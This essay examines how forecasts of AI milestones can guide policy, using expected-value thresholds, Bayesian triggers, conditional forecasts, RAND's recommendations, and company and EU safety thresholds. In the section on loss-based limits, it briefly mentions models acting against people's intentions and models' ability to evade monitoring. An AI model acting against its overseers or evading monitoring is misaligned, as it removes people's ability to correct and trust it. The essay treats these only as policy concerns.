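Forecasts of AI milestones can serve as an early warning. If forecasters think AI may soon be able to break into well-defended networks, a government can start to strengthen its own. Forecasts can also help officials set triggers, which are observable events that they agree in advance will lead to a response. They can help officials choose between policies, if forecasters estimate what would happen under each one. This is the hardest use to support, because forecasters have to judge what a policy would cause as well as what will happen.

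### When a probability is high enough

Suppose preparing for a dangerous capability costs C and would avoid a loss of L if the capability arrives. With a probability p that it arrives, the expected saving is pL, so preparing is worthwhile when

pL > C, or p > C/L.

If preparing for a dangerous capability costs $15 million and would avoid a loss of $100 million, it is worthwhile when the capability's probability is above 15%. In the XPT, superforecasters gave an average probability of about 10% to the AI results that later occurred, and experts gave about 25%. If the capability had received the same forecasts, preparing would have saved an expected $10 million by the superforecasters' figure, which is less than it cost, and $25 million by the experts' figure, which is more.

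Their disagreement affects the decision only because the threshold lies between their forecasts. If preparations cost $5 million, both groups would favour them, and if they cost $40 million, neither would. Officials who know roughly what the preparations cost and what they would save can therefore check whether a dispute between forecasters changes the decision.

The cost and the loss may be harder to estimate than the probability. If the preparations would prevent only half of the loss, the threshold doubles to 30%, and both groups would advise against them. Sarma and colleagues describe the debate over these quantities. People who want to prepare for early AGI argue that testing facilities and skilled staff would still be useful if it came late, whereas being unprepared could be disastrous. Their opponents reply that premature rules favour large companies and can hold back defensive uses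 of AI, and that nobody can count the innovations that researchers never pursued. Assuming a catastrophic loss can also justify almost any precaution, because a large enough L brings the threshold close to zero.

### Agreeing on a trigger

People who disagree about whether to act now may still agree on what would change their minds. Suppose a milestone has an 80% chance of appearing beforehand if the dangerous capability is on its way, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The table applies Bayes' rule to the two starting forecasts, using the same costs as before.

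| | Starts at 10% | Starts at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if the milestone appears | 31% | 57% |
| Probability if it doesn't | 3% | 8% |
| Expected gain from preparing now | −$5 million | $10 million |
| Expected gain from waiting for the milestone | $4.1 million | $14.75 million |

Both people would prepare if the milestone appeared and not otherwise. Even the more worried one expects to do better by waiting, because waiting usually saves the $15 million when there is no danger.

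This works only if the milestone is informative. If its chances were 75% and 60% instead, the sceptic would reach only 12% after seeing it, and the worried person would still be at 17% without it. The sceptic would then not prepare and the worried person would, whether or not the milestone was reached.

Governments also need enough time to prepare. If preparations take a year and the danger follows six months after the milestone, a government that waits for the milestone will start too late. It could instead start when forecasters give, say, a 30% chance that the milestone will appear within a year. Tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away are well suited to this. But forecasts of language models' benchmark scores have usually been too low, so a government that waited for a high probability would tend to start late.

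### RAND's advice

Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use forecasts to build scenarios instead of planning around a single date for AGI. Defence planners can prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. They look for plausible, serious scenarios, especially ones nobody has prepared for.

In the ninth round of LEAP, for example, experts forecast the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and $70 billion if it is rapid. Because losses more than double in both cases, a government could decide to spend more on preventing fraud without first settling how fast AI will improve, although the speed would affect how much more it should spend.

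Other policies depend more on timing, and the RAND team recommends a different kind of evidence for each:

| Policy | What should prompt a change |
|---|---|
| Security and safety | Demonstrated capabilities, which officials need to learn about before a model's release |
| Support for research, skills and infrastructure | Nothing; support should continue whatever the forecasts |
| Help for workers | Observed effects on jobs, wages and productivity |

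Even for workers, governments need to prepare some support before the effects appear. Retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance can take years of legislation and administrative work, so officials need to set them up before they know how many people will use them.

The team also suggests two triggers for rethinking any plan that assumes AGI is far away: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. The first trigger may be close, since the best models can already complete some tasks that take a person about a working week.

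Yet the same report warns against treating such indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI systems have passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, but none of these achievements alone led to a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances that can't be fully foreseen. The report therefore recommends that triggers prompt a reassessment rather than a fixed action.

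A reassessment limits the harm from a badly worded trigger, but officials can easily postpone it or let it end without any change. They could guard against this by deciding in advance who will do the reassessment and how soon, and by promising to publish their reasons if they change nothing.

*Integrated Strategic Forecasting* describes a method RAND and Metaculus developed for linking scenarios to forecasting questions. Analysts break a scenario into questions, re-examine their assumptions when a result surprises them, and brief policymakers in time for the next planning cycle. That cycle may be too slow for AI. Sarma and colleagues expect annual assessments to be of little use if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators continuously.

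### Why a conditional forecast isn't a causal estimate

According to Sarma and colleagues at RAND, officials have made too little use of forecasts partly because, even when they know an event has a 20% chance of happening, they don't know whether they can change that chance. To address this, the researchers propose asking conditional questions, such as how AI would progress under different levels of investment.

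In LEAP's ninth round, experts forecast the chance of a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Slowing AI down might remove less of the risk than the four fifths these figures suggest, because a world with rapid progress would probably differ in other ways too. It might have weaker regulation or fiercer competition between countries, and a policy that slowed AI might not change either. The Forecasting Research Institute says only that such questions partially identify the risk from rapid progress.

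Conditional forecasts about policies can be even more misleading, because governments tend to act when they see danger. Suppose the next generation of AI models has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and a government would restrict dangerous models 80% of the time and safer ones 20% of the time. Suppose also that, without restrictions, dangerous models have a 40% chance of causing serious harm and safer ones have a 4% chance, and that restrictions halve both risks.

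| | Chance of harm in the cases where the government makes this choice | Chance of harm if the government always made this choice |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 13.4% | 7.4% |
| Don't restrict | 7.5% | 14.8% |

A perfectly calibrated forecaster who was asked conditional questions would give the figures in the first column. An official who treated those figures as advice would think that restrictions nearly double the risk, when in fact they halve it. The forecasts are correct, but they would mislead the official because restrictions in this example are a sign of danger as well as a protection against it.

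Organisers can reduce the problem by including the level of danger in the condition. They could ask for the chance of harm if government testers rate a model as dangerous and the government restricts it, and the chance if the testers give the same rating but the government doesn't restrict it. The answers would be 20% and 40%, which correctly show that the restriction reduces harm. For this to work, the testers' rating would have to capture most of what the government knows about the danger. Where a policy can start on a small scale, officials could also choose at random who gets it first, so that the choice wouldn't depend on the danger.

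Even well-designed conditional questions are hard to score. Forecasters may predict what will happen if the government restricts an AI model and what will happen if it doesn't, but they can only check the forecast for the option the government chooses.

### Forecasts in the rules of companies and governments

Anthropic has used a forecast to decide that it has met a threshold in its own safety policy, which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two of the company's documents from November. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it was uncertain but didn't consider the model to have met the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its stock market flotation, the company said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future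 models" and its overall rate of progress.

As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. This is the kind of early warning described above, since a company that waits to observe the acceleration has less time to respond. But the forecast was Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't easily check a judgement about unreleased models. A tournament could ask independent forecasters how quickly the company's models will improve over the next year, but someone would have to publish a measurement that could settle the question.

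Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a laboratory divides its computing power. The company published its current figures and plans to have outside evaluators monitor them. If other laboratories did the same, tournament organisers could use the figures to ask forecasters directly about the automation of research.

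The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached. Companies can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. They may also take combined forecasts and surveys into account, so tournament results could influence a document that regulators read. Each company would still choose how much weight to give those results.

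It is hard to show that a government has changed a decision because of a tournament. RAND (2025) says its forecasting initiative refines the crowd's predictions to inform policy, and its method with Metaculus includes briefings. But a briefing shows only that officials heard a forecast, not that it changed their decision. Better evidence would be a published decision that cites the forecast and explains what officials would have done if the probability had been lower.

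### Limits based on a measurement

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a measure that companies could use to decide when to hold back. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, he argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a huge body of writing. It comes from the model's loss:

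loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next word)

perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. Lower is better. The loss is the logarithmic score used in forecasting tournaments with the sign reversed. (Models actually predict pieces of words, but the calculation is the same.)

Under the proposal, each laboratory could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. It would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone. Loss is useful because developers can forecast it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool. He shares Anthropic's own loss figures but gives three objections to basing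 limits on loss.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news article on Kaplan's article, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. It also reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

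Kaplan also expects the limit to be easy to evade, because companies could change how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit on pretraining would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网, he wants laboratories to track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, as well as loss.

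Regulators have already had trouble with a similar measure, the amount of computing power used to pretrain a model. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, this was a reasonable guide to a model's capabilities when officials drafted the EU AI Act, and pretraining then accounted for 90% to 99% of the computing power used in training. Developers now get large gains from other methods that the rules often don't count, such as training on text written by AI, so a threshold set then makes less sense now.

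The evasion Kaplan describes is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops working well once people treat it as a target. Companies usually want high benchmark scores, which contamination and selective reporting can inflate. But if a high score would trigger restrictions, companies may prefer a low one. Forecasters answering a tournament question about that benchmark could then have to predict how hard companies will try to stay below the threshold.

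One defence is to use several measures. Suppose three independent tests each have an 80% chance of detecting a dangerous capability and a 10% chance of a false alarm.

| Rule for acting | Chance of detecting a real danger | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one test is positive | 99% | 27% |
| At least two are positive | 90% | 3% |
| All three are positive | 51% | 0.1% |

Requiring two positive results does better than any single test on both counts, and a company would have to manipulate at least two tests to avoid detection. The results of real AI tests are correlated, so the improvement would be smaller.

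### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast can make it come true. Moore's law began as an observation about how quickly the number of components on a computer chip was growing. Chip companies then planned their research around it because they expected their competitors to keep up, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues think that forecasts of rapid AI progress may also fulfil themselves by attracting money and talented people.

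A forecast can turn out wrong because of how policymakers respond to it. Suppose the risk of a major cyberattack is 20% if the government does nothing and 10% if it acts, and the government acts whenever the published forecast is above 15%. Any forecast above 15% then lowers the risk to 10%, and any other forecast leaves it at 20%, so no single number can be right. Forecasters should instead publish both numbers and explain which action each one assumes.

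Forecasts of benchmark scores a few months ahead are less vulnerable, because companies have often already started training the models that will achieve those scores. That could change if the companies agree to slow down, and Anthropic says it would then expect its own measurements to shift. Tournament organisers may soon need to ask for forecasts with and without such an agreement.

### High scores and small effects

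Policymakers usually care about benchmark scores because of what they might mean for jobs, health or security. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than that of technical progress, will limit how fast AI transforms society. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but point out that even if it speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials still take years.

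Such a bottleneck can have a large effect. If finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight, an AI that makes the first stage four times as fast reduces the total only from 12 years to 9. A forecaster could be right about the AI and still mislead a health minister who assumed that new medicines would arrive in a quarter of the time.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their tests, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Most tournament questions about capabilities use tasks with easily checked answers.

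A system that performs well in testing can also do poorly once people start using it. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool performed well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

Whether a forecast of AI capabilities is enough depends on the decision. For security, a capability can matter before it is widely used, although Sarma and colleagues note that practical obstacles still affect how dangerous it is. For jobs and health, officials need forecasts of AI's effects. LEAP's question about cybercrime losses is a good model because it covers harm to people and has an official source that is regularly updated.

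### Out-of-date answers and shared assumptions

In LEAP's ninth survey, which closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Two days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released both models. But anyone who read the forecasts without knowing about the order would have had a poor idea of how ready governments were to intervene.

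The RAND report also went out of date quickly. In early 2026 it described the best models as well below expert level on FrontierMath, but by September one had almost reached the maximum score on the benchmark's hardest versions. Organisers can repeat important questions after major events, and AI forecasters make this inexpensive. Every published forecast should also carry the date it was made, since the report can come out weeks or months later.

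Repeating a survey won't correct a mistake that everyone involved shares. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can bias them in the same direction. The field is small enough that Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and their critic Arvind Narayanan are all in the RAND report's acknowledgements.

The team recommends bringing in economists, historians of technology and other outsiders. Outsiders are not necessarily more accurate, and members of the public did much worse than other XPT participants. Organisers could recruit people who have good forecasting records on other subjects and no ties to AI companies, and publish their forecasts separately. If these forecasts differed from insiders' forecasts, policymakers would at least know that the choice of forecasters mattered.

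### Are the probabilities reliable enough?

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more basic objection to using forecasts of AI risk in policy. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that a sound probability must come either from a record of similar events, as when an insurer sets prices using past car accidents, or from a precise model, as in poker. Neither exists for a catastrophe caused by AI, so the probabilities people give are personal judgements, and they often differ by factors of ten or more.

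The objection is strong for forecasts of extinction or global catastrophe. The conditional-tree study deliberately compared worried experts with sceptical superforecasters. The experts' average estimate of the risk of extinction was 16.8%, and the superforecasters' was 0.25%. At a threshold of either 1% or 15%, the advice would depend on which group the government asked, and nobody can score the estimates in time to find out which group is right.

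It is much weaker for short-range milestones. Many benchmarks now have years of past results, and each year brings new outcomes to check the forecasters against. Forecasts also tend to differ less. The XPT's two groups still differed enough to reverse a decision, as the 15% example shows, but officials can use past results to correct for a known bias.

The full automation of AI research has never happened, so forecasters have no past cases to learn from. Some intermediate milestones also lack a useful record, as scores on the MATH benchmark did in 2021. A 12-month deadline makes such questions quicker to score but doesn't add to the record.

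The objection also applies when officials need to know what a milestone implies. The calculation in the trigger example assumed that the milestone had an 80% chance of appearing if danger was coming and a 20% chance if it wasn't. There is no series of past AI disasters from which to estimate those figures. A tournament can show that forecasters predict the milestone well without showing that anyone knows how closely it is connected to the harm.

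Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should favour policies that work across a range of futures, and their 2026 article with Bommasani stresses society's ability to withstand harm. The RAND team gives similar advice, though it has more faith in forecasting. Better network security and independent testing are worth some money under almost any forecast. Stopping a large training run would be an expensive mistake if the danger isn't real, so officials have to estimate how likely the harm is before deciding. Forecasters' records on benchmarks are little help with that estimate.
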